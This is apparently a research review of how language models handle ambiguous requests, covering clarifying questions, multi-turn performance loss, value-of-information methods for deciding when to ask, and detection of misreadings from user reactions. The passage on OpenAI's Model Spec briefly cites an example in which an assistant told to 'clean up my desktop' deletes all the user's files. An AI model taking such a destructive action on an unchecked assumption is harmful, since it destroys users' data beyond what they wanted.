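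Now suppose that 70% of the people who might send that message mean their landlord. An assistant that always writes the letter satisfies 70% of them. One that asks first could satisfy nearly all of them, but only in its next reply, which the rater doesn't read. The rating therefore reflects the delay caused by the question but not the better reply that follows, which is why some newer training methods also reward later turns. Shaikh and colleagues add that raters without special expertise can most easily agree on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, and that this favours replies that deal with the request immediately.

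The preference data used for Mistral fit this account. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. But this count includes every kind of question, even a closing offer of more help, and the rejected replies may have been worse for other reasons. The ratings were synthetic, so they are only indirect evidence of what people prefer. A cleaner test would give raters pairs of replies that differ only in whether they ask a question.

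### Do models notice the ambiguity?

A model that doesn't ask about an ambiguous request may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have noticed it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie (there are several films). Most models correctly identified around 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each one was ambiguous. But when they were simply given the questions, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

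Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity but do not show it because training does not reward them for doing so. They did not test the claim about training, and their evidence that models recognize ambiguity is weaker than it looks. Several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of the models' success came from a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

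Looking inside the network avoids relying on what a model says about itself. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, recorded the internal activity of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as they read a question, before they wrote anything, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from this activity whether the question was ambiguous. The probe was right 91–97% of the time on new questions. Of the thousands of numbers that make up a model's internal state, a single one carried most of the signal in two of the models, and three carried most of it in the third.

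They also tested whether the signal affects behaviour. They took ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly and pushed those one to three numbers towards the values typical of questions the models had declined to answer. This turned between 12% and 52% of the direct answers into refusals or requests for clarification, while adjusting the whole internal state changed 54–93%. As with Llama 3.1 8B on RIFTS, the models could already respond in these ways but usually didn't.

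However, the probe may have learned something easier than ambiguity. The clear questions were mostly the ambiguous ones with a detail added, such as "in Russia" added to "Who was the president in 1989?" A classifier could do well by detecting extra words or place names. The signal also appeared within the first few layers, where one would expect surface features like these. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes rarely mistook ordinary trivia questions for ambiguous ones, but trivia questions tend to be detailed too.

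*Trick or Neat* (2025) adds to the doubt. It tested models on sentences that differed by small edits, and found that most models struggled to identify the ambiguous ones when asked. Ambiguous and clear sentences formed clusters in the models' internal states, but no single direction clearly represented ambiguity. Models probably register when a question is missing an obvious detail, but the evidence that they register subtler ambiguity is weak. A user's "Sam" is a subtle case because nothing in the wording looks incomplete.

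### Asking without getting the right answer

Newer models do ask questions when the set-up invites them to. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on ambiguous questions about company accounts. For instance, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its main segment. The models could ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user, a language model that knew which figure was wanted. GPT-5 asked something in 99% of cases, and its questions usually concerned the right kind of ambiguity, yet it gave the intended answer only 20% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, did so 44% of the time. Five of the models were also tested with the intended reading supplied, and they got 90–95% right.

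Wang and colleagues conclude that models ask good questions but fail to use what they learn in the answer. The test format may explain part of this failure. Half of the questions had four or more possible readings, so a "no" from the user could leave several open, and people doing the same task scored only 30%. Still, forcing GPT-5 to go through four rounds of questions cut its accuracy to 1.5%, so asking more questions did not help by itself.

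Longer conversations also seem to make models less likely to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, ClarifyMT-Bench, in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions and the shortfall grew as the dialogue went on.

### When the details arrive one at a time

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when a user reveals a request gradually. They split each of 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn. By the last turn, the assistant has all the information in the original problem.

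Fifteen models attempted each request ten times, across six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising documents. When the request was spread over a conversation, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received it all at once. Putting the same pieces into a single message, as a list, lowered scores by only about 5%, so the drop came mainly from spreading out the request and not from rewording it. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. In a smaller test of two models, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to hurt performance.

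Laban and colleagues divided the loss into lost ability and lost reliability. For each request, they took the ten scores *S* and calculated:

- aptitude = the 90th percentile of *S*
- unreliability = the 90th percentile of *S* minus the 10th percentile of *S*

A model might solve nine requests in ten every time when they are given whole, but average 60% when they are split. That drop could be a loss of ability, where the model always solves six of the ten and never the other four, or a loss of reliability, where it solves nine of them about two times in three. The real results were much closer to a loss of reliability. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad attempts at the same request.

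Ability may have fallen more than the aptitude scores suggest. Four of the six tasks were scored only as right or wrong, and on those a model that succeeds in six attempts out of ten gets the same aptitude score as one that succeeds in all ten. Some of the successes may also have been lucky early guesses.

Models scored lower when they answered early. In the arithmetic and programming tasks, they averaged 30.9 when they first offered a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Even correct final programs were 27% longer than programs written from a complete request, possibly because the models had kept parts of their earlier attempts. The timing result is only a correlation, since some requests may both invite an early answer and be harder to get right. But it fits the researchers' view that models fill gaps with assumptions and then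 rely too heavily on what they have written.

### Is guessing early a mistake?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found the same drop in newer models but explain it differently. They argue that guessing early is a reasonable response to an incomplete request, since users usually want something to work with and training penalises evasive replies. In their view, the trouble comes afterwards, because the simulated users never said a guess was wrong and just supplied the next fact, which a model could easily take as approval.

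This criticism of the test is fair, because real users often object, as the WildChat logs show. Someone who received the landlord letter would probably write "No, I mean my flatmate", whereas a simulated user of this kind might only add that Sam is staying on. The test therefore measures whether a model can revise its reading without being told it was wrong, which is close to Schegloff's fourth-position repair. It provides little evidence about how models handle an explicit correction. On the other hand, the simulated users never gave up and always supplied every detail, so Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse. Neither study shows which of these differences between simulated and real users matters more.

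Liu and colleagues go on to claim that bigger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone. They write the chance of a response *R*, given the conversation so far *C*, as a sum over the intentions *I* that the user might have:

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

Here P(*R* | *I*) reflects how well the model carries out a known intention, and P(*I* | *C*) reflects how well it infers the intention from the conversation. The argument is that users leave things out, so the conversation does not contain enough information to infer what they want, and a model can only assume they mean what an average user would mean.

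Nobody could work out how many snowballs Jay needs at the start of the conversation, but by the end of these conversations the user has supplied every detail. Models given the same details in one message did nearly as well as with the original request, so the information was sufficient and they failed to use it in conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also counts against the claim about training, because it found that training models on their own single-turn behaviour could largely close the gap.

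The study also tests a remedy, a model called the mediator that reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers that request without seeing the conversation. The mediator follows rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with the complete requests behind them, using five examples per task. Average scores rose from 48.5 to 72.6 for GPT-5.2, from 60.8 to 81.9 for a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 53.6 to 73.9 for GPT-4o-mini, recovering 55–62% of the points each model had lost. Summarising the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7, and adding a memory system raised it only to 56.5.

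Liu and colleagues present the mediator as a way to learn how a particular user expresses things, but the sample rules they publish are general. The first is to gather the facts the user has provided and ignore the AI's responses. The same rule would make sense if the real problem were that models rely too much on their own earlier replies, so the mediator's success does not favour one explanation over the other.

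### Removing the model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations from the same kind of test, replaced everything the assistant had said before its final reply with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final reply again. Their five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, which still lost 0.137 and 0.164 points on a 0-to-1 scale when requests arrived in pieces. GPT-4o lost 0.193.

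On tasks with right and wrong answers, blanking the replies turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Across all tasks, the average gain was only 0.027, or about 15% of the average loss. Scores rose by 0.223 for commands to other software but fell by 0.133 for programming, presumably because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. Some of the changes in both directions were probably due to chance, since repeating an edit did not always give the same result. But in 40 selected conversations with one model, blanking the replies worked much better than just generating the final answer again, so the earlier replies had made the answers worse in those conversations.

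Putting the three studies side by side helps to separate the causes, though the models and tasks differ.

| What the model sees before its final reply | Share of the loss recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages as sent, with the model's own replies blanked | About 15% | Li and colleagues |
| The full conversation, then a message repeating all the user's details | 44% (GPT-4o-mini), 52% (GPT-4o) | Laban and colleagues |
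| Only a request rewritten by the mediator | 55–62% | Liu and colleagues |
| Only the user's details, in a single message | 93% (GPT-4o-mini), 94% (GPT-4o) | Laban and colleagues |

In two tests by Laban and colleagues, the last message contained everything the user wanted. GPT-4o recovered nearly all of its lost performance when that message stood alone, but only about half when it followed the earlier conversation. Missing or unclear information cannot explain this difference, so the earlier conversation must have interfered. Yet blanking the model's replies helped only a little on average, so models also seem to have trouble assembling details scattered over several messages. Both problems persist even if the early guess was sensible.

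Deleting all of a model's earlier replies is too crude a remedy, because many of them do no harm. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone wrong, blanked one reply at a time, and let the model continue. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these edits improved the outcome. But on average, removing a reply helped for only 31.5% of the replies in a conversation and made things worse for another 10.8%. How recent a reply was barely predicted whether it was harmful, so a model cannot undo a bad guess just by discarding its latest reply.

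## Deciding whether to ask before answering

Asking a clarifying question can prevent a wrong guess that could distort everything a model writes afterwards. But the user has to read the question, answer it and wait, and gains nothing if the model would have guessed right anyway. Researchers therefore weigh the expected benefit of asking against the time and effort it demands of the user. Whether asking is worthwhile depends heavily on how readily users correct mistakes.

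### Comparing the options

The approach is older than language models. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability *p* that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. The expected value of acting was:

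*p* × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if the user doesn't)

Horvitz calculated the values of asking and of doing nothing in the same way, and the program took whichever option had the highest value. This gave LookOut two thresholds for *p*. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar is more of a nuisance to someone absorbed in other work, so the program should be surer before opening one. *Where Did We Go Wrong* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) uses a similar pair of thresholds after a reply has failed, to choose between keeping, checking and discarding an earlier interpretation.

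Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied the same reasoning to grounding. They suggest that people weigh the trouble of asking now against the trouble of sorting out a misunderstanding later. Their prototype receptionist estimated whether the problem lay in attention, hearing or meaning, and chose its repair accordingly. If it had probably misheard, it asked the visitor to repeat the request. If the words were clear but the visitor's goal was uncertain, it could ask the visitor to confirm its best guess. The design also made the system less likely to act on a guess after users had corrected similar ones.

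Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a version for language models. The model assigns a probability *b*(*θ*) to each thing *θ* that the user might want. The value of acting immediately is that of the best available action *a*:

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(*θ*) × *U*(*θ*, *a*)

Here *U*(*θ*, *a*) measures how well the action suits a user who wants *θ*. To value a question *q*, the model imagines each possible answer *y*, works out what it would then believe (*b* given *y*), and averages the results:

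VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y* | *q*) × *V*(*b* given *y*) − *V*(*b*)

The model asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. A question has no value if its answer would not change the action, however uncertain the model is. For example, an assistant asked only to check the spelling in a note to Sam doesn't need to know who Sam is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help people make decisions, includes control cases like this, in which a hidden fact doesn't change the best plan.

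### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose there is a 0.7 chance that Sam is the landlord and a 0.3 chance that Sam is the flatmate. The right answer is worth 10 to the user, an uncorrected wrong answer is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. If the user corrects a wrong guess, they get the right answer but lose 2 in time and effort.

| What happens | If Sam is the landlord (0.7) | If Sam is the flatmate (0.3) | Expected value |
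|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks first | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| It guesses, and the user never corrects it | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| It guesses, and the user always corrects it | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |

If the user never corrects mistakes, the assistant should ask, because the question has a benefit of 3 and a penalty of 1. If the user always corrects them, guessing is better, because a correction has a larger penalty than a question but is needed only 30% of the time.

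Real users fall in between. If the user speaks up with probability *s*, guessing is worth 7 + 2.4*s*, so asking is better when *s* is below about 0.83. At the 78.7% rate at which Shao and colleagues found users responding to friction with Claude, guessing would be worth 8.9, almost the same as asking. But that rate covers all kinds of friction and probably misses failures that users never mentioned, so *s* for misreadings could be well below it. *s* must also vary between users, and an assistant should ask more often when it has reason to think that the user won't object to a wrong guess.

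How confident the assistant should be before guessing also depends on what happens if it guesses wrong. Suppose the assistant can send the letter itself, and that giving the landlord notice by mistake is worth −20 and can't be undone. Guessing is now worth only 1, and the assistant would need to be about 97% sure for guessing to be better than asking. It would need to be 90% sure if a wrong guess only wasted a draft, and 50% sure if the user always corrected mistakes.

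The example assumes that asking always leads to the right answer, but Wang and colleagues' tests with company accounts showed that this isn't true of current models. If asking led to the right answer only 80% of the time, it would be worth 7, no better than guessing when the user never objects. The example also overstates how well corrections work, since a model may keep relying on its first reading after the user has rejected it.

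### Whether people make the same trade-off

People seem to weigh similar considerations. *Act or Clarify* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) asked 125 people how they would respond in scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Sometimes the customer almost certainly wanted one kind of drink, and sometimes they were equally likely to want either of two kinds. Uncertainty about the customer's taste made participants more likely to list every drink when the bar had four, and more likely to ask what the customer wanted when it had eight.

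In a second experiment, 120 people read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. Ratings for asking a clarifying question rose by about 20 points when there were two cabinets instead of one, but no further with a third. Making mistakes more serious, such as taking a sledgehammer to the wrong door, added only about 4 points. Participants therefore responded much more to whether there was any doubt at all than to the stakes. The situations were imagined and asking took no real effort, so people may ask less in practice.

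### How well models can make the calculation

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, choosing a flight and shopping online. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. By their count, the method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each task.

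Two games show why confidence alone is a poor guide to when to stop asking questions. Correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question deducted 0.05. In the animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions with the right answer, although the model was only 55% confident. A rule that required 90% confidence continued to seventeen questions and reached the same answer. In the diagnosis game, that rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong answer, while the value-of-information method kept asking and changed its diagnosis. These games were hand-picked, but GPT-4.1 also did better on average with the method than when it decided for itself when to stop. When it decided for itself, it asked about 18 questions per animal and got 68% right, and asked about 6 per diagnosis and got 53% right. With the method, it asked about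 11 questions per animal and got 74% right, and asked about 8 per diagnosis and got 78% right.

The method did worse when questions were expensive, as a test with Gemini on the two guessing games shows.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
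| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

An assistant that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking should do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks. In the last row it did worse, which suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. The formula depends on the model's probability estimates, which Dong and colleagues found were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

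Their calculation also leaves out the user's chance to correct a direct answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a method called REVOIR. The model writes five possible readings of a request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates how the user would answer a clarifying question and how they would correct a direct answer, and picks whichever option looks better after accounting for the effort each takes. In a test with a small Llama model on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it. It also needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method, even though the same corrections were available to them.

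REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of those preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a model that always asked by about 6 points. A model trained to decide when to ask may still have advantages, since REVOIR has to generate and score many possibilities before each reply.

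All the users in these tests were language models. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against human judgments, the two agreed on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This agreement is decent support for the simulation, but doesn't show how often real people would bother to correct a wrong answer or how annoying they would find being asked a question. In both studies, the researchers themselves decided how heavily to penalize a question.

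### Telling whether the meaning is in doubt

A model can't calculate the value of a question about Sam unless it first recognises that Sam might be someone else. One way to estimate doubt is to sample several interpretations and measure their spread, usually as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

If a model gives two readings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit if they were equally likely and 0 if the model were certain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two other methods. One used the same sampled readings but kept asking until the entropy had fallen far enough, and the other chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, both came close to REVOIR's accuracy when users could not correct answers, but they asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. Sampled readings therefore seem useful, but their spread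 alone doesn't show whether the uncertainty is worth resolving.

Sampling also can't reveal a reading that the model never produces. If all five interpretations take Sam to be the landlord, the spread is zero, so the assistant will be confident and have no reason to ask, even if Sam is someone else.

A further difficulty is that answers can vary because the model doesn't know a fact. Suppose the user asks how much notice a tenant must give, and seven sampled answers in ten say one month while three say two. The entropy is again 0.88 bits, but the question is clear, and asking what the user meant would be pointless. Information theory offers a way to separate the two kinds of doubt, if the model writes out the possible meanings *M* first and then samples several answers *A* to each:

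*H*(*A*) = *I*(*A*; *M*) + *H*(*A* | *M*)

The first term on the right measures how much the answers differ between meanings, and the second measures how much they vary once the meaning is fixed. Nearly all of the doubt would fall in the first term for the lease question and in the second for the question about notice. The distinction matters in practice. When Wang and colleagues supplied the intended reading of questions about company accounts, most errors disappeared.

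Neither Dong and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report testing whether models can make this distinction. In the diagnosis game, for example, the patient's meaning is clear but the illness is unknown. Good results there show that a model can gather missing information, a skill related to, but different from, noticing a possible misreading.

A simpler option is to tell the model to ask when it is unsure. This works poorly without some further calculation, and more reasoning doesn't seem to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was above low, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The extra reasoning apparently went into composing a better answer instead of checking what the request meant.

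Developers can also train a separate classifier to spot doubtful requests. LookOut's classifier learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. For language models, Zhang and colleagues' probes were accurate, but Shaikh and colleagues' forecaster barely beat chance on ordinary chat requests. A classifier is probably most useful in a narrow setting like LookOut's, where the same few kinds of doubt recur.

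### Alternatives to a question

Besides asking or silently guessing, an assistant can answer and state its assumption: "I've taken Sam to be your landlord. Here's a draft." This takes the user almost no effort if the assumption is right, and makes the mistake much easier to catch if it is wrong. In the worked example, if stating the assumption raised the chance of a correction from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of guessing would rise from 8.2 to about 9.2, slightly above the value of asking.

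Models sometimes do something like this already. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models maths problems that were unanswerable because information was missing or inconsistent. When the models answered anyway, they mentioned a problem in 42% (Phi-4) to 70% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of cases. The researchers' automatic labels were only 75% accurate, so the exact rates are uncertain. Mentioning that something is missing also helps less than naming the assumption and saying what would change if it were wrong. A user who skims the reply may miss either.

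An assistant can also answer several interpretations of a question, as Tsvilodub and colleagues' participants did when the list of drinks was short. For the lease question, it could write one paragraph for a landlord and one for a flatmate. By the numbers above, this is better than asking a question if reading the extra text is less trouble for the user than being asked. It becomes inefficient when there are many interpretations or each needs a long answer, and models already tend to write more than people need.

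An assistant can also give partial help that fits every likely reading of the request. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user pick. In the lease example, the assistant could explain how to end a tenancy and suggest telling Sam early, which is sensible whoever Sam is. A full provisional draft is riskier, because the model may rely on it later even if it was based on a wrong guess.

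### Too many questions and the wrong ones

Asking more often doesn't help if the questions are poor. Earlier studies reviewed by Lachenmaier and colleagues found that users prefer specific questions that fit the context, while models often ask generic ones that miss the source of the trouble. In the lease example, "Is Sam your landlord?" would be more useful than "Could you give me more details?" The same review cites evidence that models ask more clarifying questions than people do, and ask more as a conversation goes on.

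That seems to contradict the findings that models rarely ask and that they ask less in longer conversations. But the studies used different models, tasks and instructions, all of which can sharply change how often a model asks. A model that almost never asks in ordinary chat may ask far too much once a developer tells it to clarify anything unclear. Models would ask too little in some settings and too much in others if they were bad at judging when a question is worthwhile.

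Users plausibly tire of questions, but the evidence is thin. Dong and colleagues warn that frequent questions can frustrate users and erode trust, yet their calculation applies the same penalty to the first question as to the tenth. They acknowledge that measuring the real burden is an open problem. Timing also affects the burden. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites experiments in which the effect of an interruption on people's work depended on when it came. Similarly, Horvitz found that LookOut users wanted more time to read long messages before the program offered to help. A fixed penalty per question is therefore a convenient simplification that probably understates the burden of later questions in a long series.

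### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives guidance on when to ask questions. The first version, as summarised in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". By February 2025 this had become a guideline to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to the blogger thezvi's list of the rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the newer wording, a model can also deal with doubt by stating its assumptions. The guideline is only a default, and OpenAI says that developers and users can override most of the Spec's guidelines.

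The October 2025 version ties asking more closely to stakes. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This is close to value-of-information reasoning, but it leaves the model to judge how much doubt or risk justifies a question.

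It is hard to tell how well OpenAI's models follow this advice. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested them on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. Overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the results include no separate figure for clarifying questions. The published tests also average fewer than three prompts per part and don't cover agents, for which a mistaken guess can do the most damage.

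*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should also consider the purpose behind a request and any unstated standards, such as keeping code in the same programming language.

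This is sensible advice for choosing a reading, but the most plausible reading can still be wrong. In the worked example, it is wrong 30% of the time. Whether Claude should act on that reading depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether the user would point it out.

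## Recognising a misreading from what the user does next

After an assistant replies, the user's reaction is the main evidence of whether it read the request correctly. A correction such as "No, I mean my flatmate" leaves little doubt that it didn't. Most reactions are more ambiguous, because people also reword requests, complain and fall silent when the assistant has understood them.

### From "No, I mean" to silence

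The table ranks reactions to the landlord letter by how specifically they point to a misreading, with the strongest first.

| Reaction | Example | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | "No, my flatmate" | The user meant the landlord but has decided to write to the flatmate first |
| Rewording | "How can I move out and stay friends with Sam?" | The letter was for the right person but no use, so the user is trying again |
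| Restating a constraint | "It mustn't upset Sam" | The letter is too blunt |
| Irritation | "This is hopeless" | The advice is right but unwelcome |
| Terse agreement | "ok" | The user is satisfied |
| Change of subject | "What does van hire cost?" | The letter was fine and the user has moved on to the next job |
| Silence | No further message | The user has copied the letter and left |

Users correct a model less often than they repeat or reword their request, though a correction is the clearer sign of a misreading. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats with 25 language models, and found 101 reactions to the models' replies. Users repeated or reworded their request 37 times, asked for missing detail 24 times, corrected the model 18 times, said it was wrong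 without explaining why 13 times, and praised it 9 times.

When a user changes their mind, it can look just like they are correcting a misreading. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. If the user wanted a vegan recipe from the start, the request was underspecified and the assistant guessed wrong, but if they thought of it only after seeing the recipe, the assistant made no mistake. The user's wording sometimes helps distinguish the two cases, since "I mean" usually introduces an explanation of the earlier message, while "make it vegan instead" is a new request.

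Sometimes the user hasn't settled on what they want, so there is no intention to misread. In Abbaschian's invented example, a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager says this is not what was needed but cannot say what was, then asks for a call to the client, and finally for a short summary. Offering the manager a few concrete options might have helped the colleague, though rereading the original request would not have.

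An assistant can tell a misreading from a complaint about quality by checking whether the complaint fits its reply. If the user repeats that a letter mustn't upset Sam and the draft was curt, the problem is probably the tone. If the draft was already very polite, it's more likely that the assistant has the wrong Sam in mind.

A user who agrees may still have been misread. *We're running out of fuel*, a paper on why people leave misunderstandings unrepaired, retells an incident in which Clark, the psychologist who worked on grounding, ordered English breakfast tea in a café. The server asked, "That was Earl Grey?" and Clark answered "Right." He later explained that speakers may find a misunderstanding too trivial, disruptive or embarrassing to correct.

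### How much a weak signal should count

Abbaschian's taxonomy of misunderstanding, published in August 2026, distinguishes whether a misunderstanding exists from whether it has been detected. A misunderstanding exists if what the listener understood differs enough from what the speaker meant to change what the listener does or concludes. It can be undetected, detected but unresolved, or detected and resolved. Detection depends on how probable a misunderstanding is, given everything observable so far, and on how high that probability must be before the listener treats the misunderstanding as real.

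Bayes' rule shows how a user's reaction should change this probability:

P(misreading | reaction) = P(reaction | misreading) × P(misreading) / P(reaction)

Suppose an assistant misreads 20% of requests, and users respond with an explicit correction after 40% of misreadings and, because some change their minds, after 1% of correct readings. A correction then raises the probability of a misreading from 20% to 91%. If users also change the subject after 30% of misreadings and 25% of correct readings, a change of subject raises the probability only to 23%.

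An assistant that apologised every time the user changed the subject would usually be wrong. But a 23% chance that it has the wrong Sam is ample reason for it to check before emailing the letter. Abbaschian does not propose a value for the detection threshold.

A small misreading can be harder to catch than a large one. Anyone who reads a letter addressed to the wrong person will notice the mistake, but a letter that gives a date one week too early because its writer misread "next Friday" may look normal. Abbaschian therefore treats recoverability, the chance that the available means of repair will put things right, as separate from the size of the misunderstanding.

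### How well detectors work

Attempts to detect trouble automatically predate today's models. Entrants in the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge competitions had to classify whether a chatbot's latest turn left the conversation easy to continue, difficult to continue smoothly, or difficult to continue at all (*ChatChecker*, 2025). In the fifth competition, the model from *Improving Dialogue Breakdown Detection with Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) beat the next best entry by 12% in accuracy, partly because of extra training on text from Reddit.

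Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, later merged the two kinds of difficulty into one category and outperformed the earlier specialised classifiers using general-purpose language models. They tried several prompts on large models and trained a small model on explanations written by a larger one. In their design, the small model checks each turn and calls on a larger one only when necessary, which cuts running costs by 54%. *ChatChecker* improved on their simplest prompt by also giving GPT-4o a list of error types.

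We can learn little about misreading from these scores, because the detector evaluates the chatbot's turn before the user has reacted to it. In one example, a chatbot says it is nice to go shopping alone and then, two turns later, that it is fun to go with somebody. A detector can catch that contradiction from the text. But the landlord letter is coherent and relevant, so a good breakdown detector should not flag it.

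Detectors that look at the user's reaction have more evidence, but early ones were unreliable. In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open model, to find and classify users' feedback. It found 58 of 101 cases, but only 43% of its flags were correct. Some of its mistakes were debatable. For example, one user was told how a chatbot worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral counted this as a request for missing detail, while the researchers considered it a new question.

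Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, set a harder test by labelling every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. The task is difficult for people too. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations and agreed on whether a turn contained feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

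Both detectors used models that are now old. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, label conversations from WildChat. The models' agreement was 0.70 on whether the user had corrected the assistant and about 0.6 on whether the user was frustrated or had repeated a request. It fell to 0.55 on whether the assistant had missed the user's intent, and to 0.20 on whether it had silently assumed something. This suggests that users' reactions are easier to recognise than the misreadings behind them, although two models can agree and both be wrong.

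### Training on users' reactions

If a model can recognise these reactions, developers can use them as training data without paying anyone to rate replies. The clearest success comes from a game in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024). A person and a model saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the person described three to five of them for the model to select. After each round of games, the original version of the model judged from the player's later messages whether the player was satisfied with each selection. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the selections that the original version had judged positively.

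Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. Players getting better at describing shapes cannot fully explain the rise, because the initial model still won only 33% when the researchers brought it back at the end. The judging model was bad at the game, but it could recognise "great!" or "not again" without knowing which shape was right. More than 90% of the selections it marked as positive had in fact drawn a positive or neutral reaction.

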